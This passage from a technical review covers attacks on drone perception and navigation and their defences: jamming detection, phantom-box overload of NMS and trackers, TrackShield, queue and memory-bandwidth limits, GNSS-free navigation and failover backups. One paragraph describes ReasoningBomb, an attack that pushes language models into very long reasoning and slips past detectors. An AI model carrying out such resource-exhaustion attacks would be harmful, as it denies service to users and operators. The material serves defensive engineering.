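A detector learns what is normal from its training data, but normal conditions vary. Bouferroum and colleagues found that people walking past caused most of the false positives in their detector's first stage, because a moving body changes the Wi-Fi signal much as weak jamming does. They tested one model of jammer in a 4 by 5 metre room and expect each new site to need its own calibration. A factory with metal machinery and shift changes would be a harder test.

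Normal conditions also change over time. Pourghasem and colleagues warn that growing vegetation, ageing hardware and software updates can gradually make a detector less accurate.

Panitsas and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for relying on simulated data, which may not reflect a real network. Their own data came from real transmissions, but only within one 80-square-metre area. When Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt the detector for their own data, it caught 99.1% of known attacks but only 44.8% of new ones. As with the Raspberry Pi classifier, the change of input may explain part of the drop.

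Averages can hide how much performance varies. Bessouf and colleagues' smallest model scored about 85% both on recordings made indoors with a still set-up and on recordings with vehicle movement. But the standard deviation between test rounds was 1.1 percentage points on the indoor data and 11.9 on the vehicle data. The average is therefore a poor guide for a moving device, whose accuracy could fall to 73% in some conditions.

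A fairer test keeps whole flights, places or types of jammer out of the training data. The East Texas A&M team held out whole flights. *JaGNet* tested its GNSS detector on both a new route and unfamiliar jammers, and also timed it on a Raspberry Pi 5.

Attackers may also adapt their interference to the detector. Bouferroum and colleagues simulated this with a program that alters jammed data to look normal. The altered data got past CITADEL 4.2% of the time on average, but 16.3% of the time when the jammer swept across frequencies. A rebuilt version of JamShield missed 92.3% of the altered attacks. The program made all its changes digitally, whereas a real attacker would have to produce them by radio while still jamming the link.

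## How can a system limit the work an input causes?

A limit on output length applies to every input, so it works even when a detector misses an attack. Gu and colleagues' survey describes ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes language models write very long chains of reasoning. More than 98% of its prompts got past each of the three detectors tested. A length limit would stop the output for all of them at the same point.

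A limit on work degrades results for legitimate inputs that need more work than it allows. In normal operation, how much it degrades them depends only on where the operator sets the limit. A sensible limit is easier to find for some tasks than for others. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, but nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a hard question will need. Software can limit a language model's work by counting tokens and stopping the model. An instruction to be brief doesn't set a limit, because the model may write more anyway.

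### Ten thousand boxes in, 300 out

Suppose an attack sends 10,000 candidate boxes into duplicate removal (NMS) and 300 come out. An admission cap limits how many boxes enter this stage, and an emission cap limits how many leave it. The table shows how many comparisons NMS would need in the worst case, where it compares every pair of boxes.

| Limit | Boxes in | Boxes out | Most comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
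| None | 10,000 | 300 | 50 million |
| Emission cap of 10, applied at the end | 10,000 | 10 | 50 million |
| Emission cap of 10, stopping once NMS has kept 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Admission cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 300 | 500,000 |

Capping the number of boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) outputs speeds it up only if the software stops once it reaches the cap. Common YOLO software keeps going, so the limit of 10 in the *Latency NMS Attacks* retest protected only the stages after NMS.

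The admission cap cuts the comparisons by a factor of 100, but the time may fall by less. In Wang and colleagues' model, NMS takes a fixed minimum time up to a certain number of boxes, above which the time grows with the square of the number of boxes. The software also has to find the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes, though this takes far less work than comparing all the pairs.

For a language model, a limit on output tokens also limits the work of writing, but not the time spent reading a long prompt.

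A system can stop a stage that exceeds a time limit. Some YOLO software sets a limit for NMS and skips the remaining pictures in a batch once it is reached. This bounds the delay directly, but the tracker then gets no boxes for those pictures.

### Limits inside the tracker

SlowTrack can overload a tracker even if the detector passes on at most 500 boxes per frame, because false tracks build up. If the tracker keeps each lost object for 30 frames, 500 new false tracks per frame could leave it with about 15,000 tracks. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts limits inside the tracker.

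They used ByteTrack, which matches boxes to tracks in three rounds. It starts with the high-scoring boxes, goes on to the lower-scoring ones, and finally deals with new tracks that it hasn't yet confirmed. Before each round, a guard that is always on admits only a set number of tracks and boxes. The team based these caps on the 99th percentile of the numbers in normal video. In the main test, the caps allowed at most

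24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs of tracks and boxes per frame, however many phantoms the attack created.

TrackShield also monitors six quantities, such as the number of tracks and the share of boxes that match a track, and compares them with their recent normal levels. If a frame looks abnormal, it allows at most 15 new tracks. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes tracks as suspicious if they meet two of three conditions: being less than three frames old, having been matched fewer than twice, and having low confidence. TrackShield uses counts and ratios instead of running times because heat or another program can also slow the processor.

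The test, on a Jetson AGX Orin, used a 50 ms deadline because the system took more than 33 ms per frame even without an attack.

| Condition | Average tracks | Tracking time (ms) | Missed deadlines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0% |
| Normal, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 | 0% |
| SlowTrack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.90 | 100% |
| SlowTrack, without the guard | 365 | 44.18 | 100% |
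| SlowTrack, guard only | 490 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| SlowTrack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The guard alone removes most of the delay, but most frames are still late because the tracks it keeps out of the matching rounds stay in memory and the tracker has to update them. Deleting tracks removes most of the remaining delay. TrackShield takes about 1 ms per frame, which is little compared with the whole system's time but adds about a third to the tracker's normal time.

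With full TrackShield, the tracker ran on time under attack but missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real objects marked in the video frames. Without any defence it missed 8,263, though the ones it found were mixed in with 189,508 false detections. The original paper shows a much larger loss of accuracy than the figures quoted earlier. The standard tracking score, which can be negative because it subtracts false detections, fell from 57.57 to −1,544 without a defence and to about zero with TrackShield.

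The main reason is TrackShield's deletion rule. A person who has just come into view always has a young track with few matches, so during a sustained attack TrackShield deletes every new track. The tracks of people it was already following gradually stop matching and expire. A gentler rule kept about 51 tracks, but the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real objects.

With this defence, a search drone's tracker could report on time that a field is empty when there are people in it. That is safer than a late report only if the flight software also receives a warning that the tracker is under attack. The team argues that on-time output at least gives monitoring and backup systems a chance to react.

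TrackShield also can't limit work done before it runs. Some trackers use a second neural network to compare the appearance of every detected object, so that they don't confuse one person with another. The attack raised one such tracker's time to 26.65 seconds per frame. TrackShield cut this to 10.94 seconds, of which the appearance comparison took about 10.85. A cap between the detector and the tracker, like the one in *TrackFlood*, would limit that work too.

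The team used an attack designed for the undefended tracker and set no limit on how visible the attack's changes to the picture could be. Nobody has tested TrackShield against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker still couldn't exceed the 564 pairs, but might overload another stage or make phantoms that look normal to the monitor.

### What a limit costs in a crowd

TrackShield lowered the normal tracking score by only about one point, to 56.51, but its caps were based on normal frames from the same recording as the test. A drone that flies from open country to a festival would need different caps.

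The tests on other recordings suggest how large the risk is in crowded scenes. Six of the seven recordings averaged between 10 and 21 tracks. In these six, the attack overloaded the tracker, and TrackShield made tracking 23 to 27 times faster. The seventh was the most crowded, with an average of 41.5 tracks. If the main test's cap of 24 tracks in the first matching round were applied to it, about 17 tracks would have to wait in an average frame.

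TrackShield had its own caps for that recording but still did badly. The attack only raised the number of tracks to 50.2 and slowed the whole system by 6%, but TrackShield cut the number to 4. TrackShield probably did more harm than the attack, because most of the original tracks presumably followed real people.

The score also depends on the monitor's sensitivity. At the most sensitive setting, TrackShield reacted to nearly every normal frame, and the score fell from 57.57 to 17.43. Exempting each new track in its first frame and relaxing the rule on matches raised the score to 56.99, so tuning can avoid most of this loss.

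Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed limit is especially hard to choose for tasks such as counting crowds or monitoring traffic. The retest's limit of 10 objects suited its test pictures, none of which contained more than that, but a picture of a busy junction could easily exceed it.

### A full queue loses data

Some systems pass each detected object to another model, so one false detection can cause far more computation than the detector used to produce it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked several such systems in *AESOP*. In their traffic-monitoring example, a detector sends people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face, so the attack makes the detector report many cars that aren't there.

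They then tried three common ways of handling heavy load: ignoring low-confidence detections, processing items in batches of 16, and limiting the queues between models. The first and last rows of the table give results for ten normal pictures, and the other rows give results for ten altered ones.

| Set-up | Pictures per second | Plate-reader runs | Detections discarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
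| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold and batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batches and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |
| Normal, limited queues | 0.550 | 6 | 0 |

Batching doubled the speed but did not reduce the number of plates to read. The limited queues restored the speed to between 50% and 70% of normal but discarded about 96% of the detections. An operator who watched only the frame rate would think the system had largely recovered.

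Li and colleagues estimate that such a system would fail to record about 96% of passing vehicles, because the queue discards both real cars and phantoms, but they didn't count how many real cars got through. They ran the test on a server graphics card, where the system needed nearly two seconds per picture even without an attack. A smaller computer might miss more vehicles.

Altering just one picture in a hundred cut the speed of an undefended system by about half, from 0.66 to 0.32 pictures a second. A filter trained to recognise altered pictures caught the altered picture in three of five trials, which kept the speed normal. It missed the picture in the other two, and the speed fell to 0.30 pictures a second.

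Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, giving each route through the system its own work budget, based on its normal share of the traffic. A flood of phantom cars would then use up the plate reader's budget, and the operator would see which route was overloaded.

### Fewer phantoms in the first place

A detector that produces fewer phantoms needs fewer limits. Wang and colleagues retrain the detector for the hardware it will run on. They first work out how many boxes, *n*, the hardware can process in the time left after the neural network has run:

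*α* · *n*² / *S* + *β* · *n* / *B* < *T* − *T*(network)

Here *T* is the time allowed per frame, *S* is how fast the GPU compares boxes, *B* is how fast data moves between the GPU and the main processor, and *α* and *β* are scaling factors. The defense then trains the detector on altered pictures until the average number of boxes it produces under attack is within this capacity. The training concentrates on the background, such as empty road or sky, because phantoms appear there more easily than on real objects.

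On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, which cut the time per frame from 77 to 23 ms. The search drone would meet its 50 ms deadline again. But the detector becomes less accurate in normal conditions, as these mAP scores for YOLOv5s show.

| Pictures | Normal, before | Normal, after | Overload attack, before | Overload attack, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
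| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| Driving (BDD) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

The detector loses almost a third of its normal score on driving pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that these pictures contain small objects and a lot of background, which leaves more room for phantoms. A drone's view of open country is similar, so the search drone's detector might also lose much of its score. The training controls the average number of boxes, not the maximum, so a particular picture could still exceed the hardware's capacity. An admission cap could cover such cases.

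A system can clean each picture before detection without replacing its detection model. Gu and colleagues' survey cites a test in which randomly changing the picture's height cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked version of YOLOv5. In the *Latency NMS Attacks* retest, a purifier based on an image-generating model brought the number of boxes after NMS back to about normal, at 5. JPEG compression did nearly as well on YOLOv8, except against *Overload*, which still left 55 boxes. The box counts don't measure time, and a purifier that runs a large model on every frame could take a drone more time than it saves.

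Cleaning helped less in the traffic-monitoring system. When one picture in ten was altered, adding noise to the pictures or smoothing them raised the speed from 0.037 to between 0.16 and 0.18 pictures a second, still far below the normal 0.66. An attacker who accounts for the cleaning can also defeat it, as *GateDrain* found with confidence gates.

### Keeping the flight software running

A drone can tolerate delays in its detector better than delays in its flight software. The operating system can therefore give the flight software a higher priority, so that it runs first when both need the same processor core. But priority doesn't control how programs use shared memory, so the lowest-priority programs in Bechtel and Yun's test still disrupted the positioning software.

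MemGuard, an addition to Linux, limits how much memory traffic each core can generate. It counts a core's memory requests, and if the core uses up its allowance, MemGuard pauses it until the next period starts. *DeepPicar* (2017) used periods of 1 ms to protect the neural network that steers a small car. The network needed at least 400 megabytes a second of memory bandwidth to run at full speed, and limiting the other programs' memory traffic kept it fast.

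Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested the same method on a real quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 3. They confined untrusted software to one of the four cores and prevented it from raising its own priority. When a program on that core flooded the memory during a flight, the drone drifted and crashed. With MemGuard on, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied. This evidence is unusually direct because it measures the effect on the aircraft rather than on one program, but the paper shows only one flight with MemGuard and one without.

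Robots that use ROS 2, a common system for connecting robot software, can have similar protection without changes to the operating system. *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) provides it on a Jetson AGX Orin. When a program exceeds its allowance, a higher-priority task that does nothing takes over its core within 0.2 ms, which is fast enough for a drone with a 50 ms deadline. If the program reports its own memory use 1,000 times a second, it runs about 6% slower. Checking from another core avoids nearly all of that slowdown but takes up the other core.

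A limit on total memory traffic can still fail, because main memory is divided into banks, as the cache is. If every request goes to a different row of the same bank, each has to wait about 60 nanoseconds for the one before. With 64 bytes per request, that gives

64 bytes / 60 nanoseconds ≈ 1.07 gigabytes a second

Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured 1.04 gigabytes a second on a Jetson AGX Orin when all traffic went to one memory bank, about 0.5% of the board's peak of 205 gigabytes a second. An attacker can therefore tie up a bank with very little traffic. A limit on total traffic low enough to prevent this would leave nearly all of the memory's bandwidth unused. The researchers instead limit the traffic to each bank, which let other programs move 5.74 times as much data on average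 as under a total limit, with the same protection. They tested this on a simulated processor, and it requires new hardware.

When input overloads a detector or tracker, these methods keep the overload from spreading to the flight software, which can then land the drone or continue without the detector. None of them speeds up the overloaded detector or tracker.

### Does any defence protect the whole system?

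Limiting each stage separately doesn't guarantee that the whole system meets its deadline. Suppose a system with a 33 ms deadline has three stages that normally take 10 ms each, and each is capped at 20% above its normal time. An attack that stays within every cap can still raise the total to 36 ms. The designer has to choose caps so that the longest times for all the stages, including those without a cap, add up to no more than the deadline.

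Gu and colleagues' survey found no defence shown to limit the work an input causes across a complete system. The survey looked for tests that follow an attack through at least two stages and measure the final result, such as missed deadlines or collisions. It names TrackShield, which has the same lead author, as the closest. TrackShield reduced missed deadlines for the whole camera system, but it limits only the matching of boxes to tracks. An attack can get around that limit, as the slow appearance comparison shows.

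## What can replace a jammed sensor?

A search drone that loses GNSS still has motion sensors, which need no outside signal. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed, and its gyroscopes measure turns. In a method called dead reckoning, the software starts from the last known position, adds up the accelerations to get the drone's speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled.

### Why dead reckoning drifts

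Adding up the readings also adds up their errors. If an accelerometer has a constant error *a*, the calculated speed is wrong by *a* · *t* after *t* seconds, and the position is wrong by

½ · *a* · *t*²

A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²) and 450 metres off after five (½ × 0.01 × 300²).

Gyroscope errors make the position error grow even faster. The software has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, and if its estimate of which way is down is wrong, it counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees produces the 0.01 m/s² in the example. If the gyroscope drifts by 10 degrees an hour, the tilt error keeps growing, so the position error grows with the cube of time, reaching 17 metres after one minute and more than 2 kilometres after five.

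Better sensors slow the drift but don't stop it. In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) flew a high-end inertial system on a small aircraft. When the system was supplemented only with airspeed, its position was off by 19.3 kilometres after 365 kilometres. Wind is a likely reason, because airspeed is measured relative to the air, which may itself be moving. When the system also received the aircraft's velocity in three dimensions, the error fell to 319 metres.

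### Measuring movement with a camera

Visual odometry gets this missing speed information from a camera. The software picks out distinctive points in one frame, such as the corners of a roof, finds them again in the next, and calculates how the camera must have moved. Most systems combine the result with readings from the motion sensors.

The power this computing takes varies a lot. In *LEVIO*, Kühne, Vogt and colleagues (2026) list one system that uses 3.8 watts on a Raspberry Pi module and another that uses 5.4 watts on a Jetson Xavier NX. Their own system runs at 20 frames a second on a small eight-core processor, using less than 0.1 watts and 1 megabyte of memory. They estimate that an ordinary single-core microcontroller would need about 300 ms per frame, six times the 50 ms available at that rate.

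These savings make LEVIO less accurate. On five recordings of drone flights in a machine hall, its error ranged from 0.9 to 8.3 metres, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 metres for VINS-Mono, a system designed for desktop computers. But desktop systems don't always work with less data. When the team gave smaller images to ORB-SLAM3, another desktop system, its error on one recording rose from 0.37 to 1,528 metres.

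LEVIO's test used recorded flights. Ozturk, Akan and colleagues (2026), in *TinyCVIO*, ran their system on a 5.1-gram circuit board with 520 kilobytes of memory during nine real flights of a very small drone. The system's average error was only 3.5 to 3.7 centimetres. However, its camera follows small LED boards that somebody has to place on level ground beforehand, so it could work in a warehouse but not in a search for a missing person.

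An ordinary camera is of little use in the dark, and a plain surface gives it few points to follow. Werner, Čapek and colleagues tested two popular programs in a simulator for *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025). ORB-SLAM3 lost track in places without texture, and RTAB-Map became unreliable above 2 metres a second, about a quarter of the search drone's speed. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) reports that a visual system drifted by more than 13% of the distance travelled on difficult recordings. At that rate, the search drone would be about 325 metres off after five minutes at 30 km/h, not much better than the 450 metres in the dead-reckoning example.

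D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, had a drone create its own landmarks by dropping markers or marking walls. In a corridor, their full system cut position error by about 35%, though they flew each configuration only five times. Radar is another option because it doesn't need light. *Embedded Bare-Metal Radar-Inertial Odometry* (2026) ran a radar system on a microcontroller, but its height estimate drifted unless the drone also had a barometer.

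### Matching the ground to a stored map

A map can remove accumulated drift, because each correct match gives a new position that doesn't depend on the previous one.

Werner and colleagues used this method to win a competition in which drones had to fly a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres without GNSS. Their drone used lidar to build a height map of its surroundings, up to 60 metres across and divided into one-metre squares. The software marked every place where the height changed by more than 5 metres, which picks out buildings and trees but not cars and fences. It then searched a stored map for the same pattern.

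A single match with the map can be ambiguous, so the software kept many guesses about the drone's position. It moved each guess according to the visual odometry and favoured those whose surroundings kept matching the map. All of this ran on an Intel i7 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics processor. Only this team achieved kilometre-scale flights, although its compass became less reliable near steel-reinforced concrete.

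The maps can be small. At one byte per square metre, a height map of a 10 × 10 kilometre area takes 100 megabytes. Building outlines take even less. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) compared buildings seen from the air with a map of the Denver area. One search covered 113 square kilometres and 64,662 buildings. At ten corners per outline and eight bytes per corner, that map would take about 5 megabytes. The final position error on seven real flights ranged from 4.3 to 40.7 metres.

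Muradoğlu and colleagues point out that camera-based matching fails over oceans and deserts. The search drone would also have few buildings to match in open country. Maps also go out of date. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) notes that even a method that copes with changes in light and season can't match a structure that no longer exists. A drone searching for survivors after an earthquake could have this problem.

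At night, a thermal camera can help. *Lights Out* (2026) matched thermal images to a labelled 3D map. On a flight around a pier, errors exceeded 5 metres only in certain kinds of scene.

A wrong map match can be worse than no match. *SCC-Loc* (2026) describes places that look so similar that the software finds a consistent set of matching points but calculates a position far from the true one. The drone therefore needs to check a map-matched position against its expected movement, as it would a GNSS position.

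### Navigating by the Earth's magnetic field

Rocks in the Earth's crust slightly change the magnetic field from place to place. According to Muradoğlu and colleagues, these variations are typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, in a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. A navigation system can compare readings from a sensitive magnetometer with a magnetic map made for purposes such as mineral exploration.

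Magnetic navigation works in darkness and cloud, and it is very hard to jam. A magnet's field weakens with the cube of the distance, so an attacker on the ground would have trouble affecting a distant aircraft. The aircraft itself is a bigger problem, since its metal and wiring can produce interference 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the variations in the Earth's magnetic field used for navigation. The software has to learn this interference and subtract it.

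Muradoğlu and colleagues work for Q-CTRL, which developed the system they tested. They compared it with the high-end inertial system in tests aboard an aircraft and a rented van.

| Test | Other speed input | Distance (km) | Inertial error (m) | Error with magnetic navigation (m) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flight at 3,600 feet | airspeed | 365 | 19,313 | 515 |
| Flight at 3,600 feet | 3D velocity | 365 | 319 | 22 |
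| Flight at 15,000–19,000 feet | airspeed | 300 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Van | none | 18 | 1,200 | 180 |

The airspeed rows are a better guide to a flight without any GNSS than the best-known result, 22 metres, because the team says such a flight would rely on onboard airspeed sensors. An error of 515 metres after 365 kilometres is excellent, but that accuracy is much less useful to a search drone, which flies at most 20 kilometres (40 minutes at 30 km/h) and has to direct rescuers to one person.

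*Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) reports better results, with position errors of 14 to 15 metres on one flight with a low-noise magnetometer. Adding a neural network to remove the aircraft's magnetic interference made almost no difference with that sensor.

Standard embedded processors can handle the processing, but the sensors are bulky. Each Q-CTRL magnetometer head weighs about 70 grams and uses up to 15 watts, more than the search drone's computer does. The smallest version, with its electronics and a second magnetometer, would take up 4.2 litres, not counting the inertial system.

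Magnetic navigation is less precise where the magnetic field hardly varies, which is more common over water than over land. Public world maps of the field have a resolution of only about 3 kilometres and cover the oceans poorly. Test data for small drones is also lacking, according to *FlightMagNav* (2026), which provides measurements from low, slow flights over about one square kilometre.

### Flight tests in 2026

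Several organisations reported successful flights without GPS in 2026, but their announcements leave out most of the figures needed to judge them.

Northrop Grumman, a US arms manufacturer, tested magnetic navigation software from SandboxAQ on its Lumberjack attack drone. The first flight was on August 11, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Test Flies Lumberjack One-Way Attack System With Magnet Navigation*. In a press release carried in Seapower Magazine as *Northrop Grumman’s Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026), Northrop calls the system "jam-proof" and reports that it worked reliably without GPS, including over open water. SandboxAQ (2026) says its engineers installed the software on the drone's existing systems in less than an hour.

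Neither company's announcement says how far or how long the drone flew, or gives its position error. The test also combined magnetic and visual navigation, so a good result wouldn't show how much the magnetometer contributed. The Lumberjack is not a small drone, at 36 kilograms (Szondy, 2026, *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop’s Lumberjack drone*). A US military branch plans to test several of them, according to Shephard's *US military plans multi-UAV trials with Northrop Grumman quantum-navigated Lumberjack*.

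In October, the US Navy announced that a drone had carried out mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot. According to the Navy's account in Seapower Magazine, *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the drone recognises the ship with its camera and predicts how the deck will rise and fall. This gives its position relative to the ship, which is what it needs to land. The Navy gives much less detail about how the drone finds its way back to the ship, and no figures for position error, distance, sea state or number of landings.

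In June, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Honeywell tested a magnetic navigation system on an airliner-sized jet over the Pacific. After 4 hours and 23 minutes, it had improved position accuracy by 89% compared with traditional backup methods, according to the unit's statement in DefenseScoop's *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation*. The statement doesn't include the error in metres. If the backup was 10 kilometres off, an 89% reduction would leave an error of 1.1 kilometres.

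### Measuring the distance to other drones

Drones that fly together can measure the distances between them by radio. Goudar and Schoellig (2026), in *Decentralized and Fully Onboard*, combined these distances with visual odometry on small drones flying in formation, indoors and under trees. Each drone calculates only its own position, using the latest estimates from its neighbours, so the drones don't need a central computer or a constant exchange of sensor data. The drones kept their relative positions to within decimetres.

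Distances between drones determine the shape of the group but not its location. In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025), researchers cut off the GNSS data of three hovering drones at the same time. The drones stayed in formation without colliding, but the whole group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres a second.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Comparing distances can expose a single drone with a false GNSS position, which is one of the checks in *SwarmRaft* (2025). But if spoofing shifts every drone's position by the same amount *b*, the distance between any two of them stays the same:

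|(*x*₁ + *b*) − (*x*₂ + *b*)| = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|

In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), some of the drones have a separate source of absolute position, such as map matching. Radio beacons at known locations can also provide absolute position if their reported positions are accurate. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) found an average position error of about 0.6 metres in a simulated search at sea with reliable coastal beacons. When the beacons' reported positions drifted, the error rose to 1.27 metres and the search took 299 seconds instead of 228.

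### Detectors that can work without lidar

Navigation methods can't help a detector that has lost its lidar or cameras. One solution is to remove sensor data at random during training. The software blanks out the lidar data in some examples and the camera images in others, so the model has to learn to find objects with either one alone.

CMT, one of the detectors compared earlier, was trained with this method. Without lidar, CMT kept more than half of its normal score, while BEVFusion detected almost nothing. The method adds no computation on the device, because the random removal happens only during training. It also saves the memory that a separate camera-only backup detector would need.

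Park and colleagues instead built a detector with separate expert branches for lidar, for cameras and for both together. A small network chooses a branch for each possible object, based on the quality of the sensor data. If the lidar covers only the view ahead, the detector can use both sensors there and the cameras alone everywhere else. Each object goes through only one branch, which limits the extra computation, but the device has to store all three branches and run the network that chooses between them. A false signal that looks healthy could also make that network choose the wrong branch.

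### Filling a gap with predictions

A system can also ignore an attacked sensor and use a model's prediction of its reading until the attack ends. In a Kalman filter, this means leaving out the GNSS correction and continuing to predict the position from the motion sensors. The error after *t* seconds is then at most about

*d* + *v* · *t* + ½ · *a* · *t*²

where *d* and *v* are the errors in position and speed when the predictions start. Suppose these are 2 metres and 0.5 metres a second, and the acceleration error is again 0.01 m/s². After 30 seconds, the position could be 21.5 metres off, and 15 of those metres would come from the initial speed error. The system therefore has to detect the attack early, before false readings have affected its estimates of position and speed.

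The simulated search at sea included a 10-second loss of distance measurements. The drones still finished in 226 seconds, with a position error of 0.62 metres. But 10 seconds is an easy test, because an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² adds only half a metre to the position error in that time. A jammer could easily stay on longer.

When a sensor reading is suspect, Silva's drone hovers instead of replacing the reading, and it returns home if the problem lasts more than two seconds. Silva reports that the security system reduced unsafe actions by more than 85%, but this figure doesn't measure the share of missions completed. Hovering in place and returning home both require a fairly good position estimate, so a drone that has lost GNSS needs visual odometry or another substitute to do either.

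### Backups that fail together

A backup needs to rely on a different signal from the sensor it replaces. A second GNSS receiver is light and cheap, but a jammer that blocks the first would block it too. Many of the substitutes for GNSS depend on the same camera. If glare blinds the search drone's only camera, the drone loses its detector, visual odometry and map matching at once.

| Condition | Visual odometry | Camera map matching | Magnetic navigation | Ranging between drones |
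|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | fails without lighting | may work with a thermal camera | works | works |
| Open water | unreliable | fails | works, often less precisely | works |
| Plain, featureless ground | unreliable | unreliable | works | works |
| Jamming of GNSS only | works | works | works | works, but the group can drift |
| Jamming of the ranging radio | works | works | works | fails |

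The best daytime combination for the search drone is probably visual odometry with map matching, because the drone already carries the camera and computer. If visual odometry used an extra 3.8 watts, a 40-minute flight would be about 40 seconds shorter, assuming as before that the motors and other parts draw 200 watts. Visual odometry would also take processing time from the detector and tracker, leaving less to spare during a latency attack.

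A magnetometer that used 15 watts would shorten the flight by about two and a half minutes, and carrying its weight would shorten it further. Ranging requires a radio on every drone and at least one reliable reference point. A thermal camera would help with both navigation and finding people at night, so its cost and weight are easier to justify than those of a sensor used only as a backup.

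## What can take over when a model or server stops answering in time?

If the search drone's server is slow to reply, the drone can use its own smaller detector, as the cars in Tavori and colleagues' simulation did whenever the cloud took longer than 250 ms. If the onboard detector is late too, a much simpler program may still keep the drone level. As a last resort, the drone can land. The table starts with the backups that preserve the most function.

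| Backup | What the drone keeps | When the backup doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on another server | full accuracy | the radio link is jammed |
| A smaller model on the drone | most detections | the drone's own processor is overloaded |
| An early exit from the main model | a rougher answer | another stage, such as the tracker, causes the delay |
| A simple, verified controller | stable flight, but no search | the controller's sensors or processor fail too |
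| Landing | at best, a safe end to the flight | there is nowhere safe to land |

A backup has to start early enough to meet the deadline. With a 50 ms deadline, the drone can wait at most 35 ms for the server before starting the small detector, which takes 15 ms. The drone can instead run the small detector on every frame and replace its answer if the server returns a better one in time. This uses more energy, but it lets Bounded Escalation, the limit on offloading described earlier, return an answer immediately when the server rejects a picture.

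The early-exit networks described above normally stop once a prediction is confident enough, but they could also stop when time runs out and use the latest prediction, without needing a second model. Suppose a network has exits after a third, two-thirds and all of its layers, and normally takes 24 ms to run in full. If another program halves its speed, it reaches these exits after 16, 32 and 48 ms, so with a 40 ms limit it can still use the prediction from the second exit. Gu and colleagues suggest designing such networks with a guaranteed maximum depth, whatever the confidence, but call the idea largely unexplored.

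### Smaller backups on other servers

Cloud operators often protect a model by keeping a full copy on another server. Edge servers may not have enough memory for that, so *FailLite* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller versions of the models as backups.

Large models often need a lot of extra memory for a small gain in accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier, is 5.1 times smaller than ConvNeXt-Large but only 1.89% less accurate. Small models also load faster. One 158-megabyte model took 594 ms to load from disk, while an 806-megabyte model from the same family took 2,294 ms.

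FailLite uses two kinds of backup. A warm backup is already in memory and can answer as soon as requests reach it. A cold backup stays on disk, so it takes up no memory until FailLite loads it. The operator lists the critical applications, and FailLite gives each of them a warm backup. It chooses the versions and servers that give the highest total of

accuracy × requests per second

across these applications, counting the most accurate model in each family as 100%. Each backup has to fit on its server, answer within the application's time limit, and run on a different server from the main model. FailLite also reserves part of the free capacity for cold backups.

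Finding the best combination takes too long once a server has failed, so FailLite uses a quicker method for cold backups. It divides the free capacity by the amount full-size backups would need. If they would need 20 gigabytes and 10 are free, it looks for versions about half the full size. It tries to put each one on the server with the most free space, using a smaller version if necessary, and then upgrades backups where space remains. To restore service quickly, it loads the smallest version first and replaces it with the chosen one later.

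Wu and colleagues tested FailLite on six servers running 46 applications, half of them critical. Backups could use 20% of the capacity. In each run, they stopped the model software on one server. FailLite recovered every affected application, with an average recovery time of 175.5 ms and an average accuracy loss of 0.6%. When they kept full-size backups in memory instead, only 85.9% of the applications recovered on average, because the other backups didn't fit.

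Some applications took much longer than average to recover. One that had to load its backup from disk took 1,316 ms, while another with a small warm backup took 85 ms. These times start only when FailLite detects the failure, which happens when two regular signals in a row from a server are missing. Detection typically took 65 ms, so the average interruption was about 240 ms.

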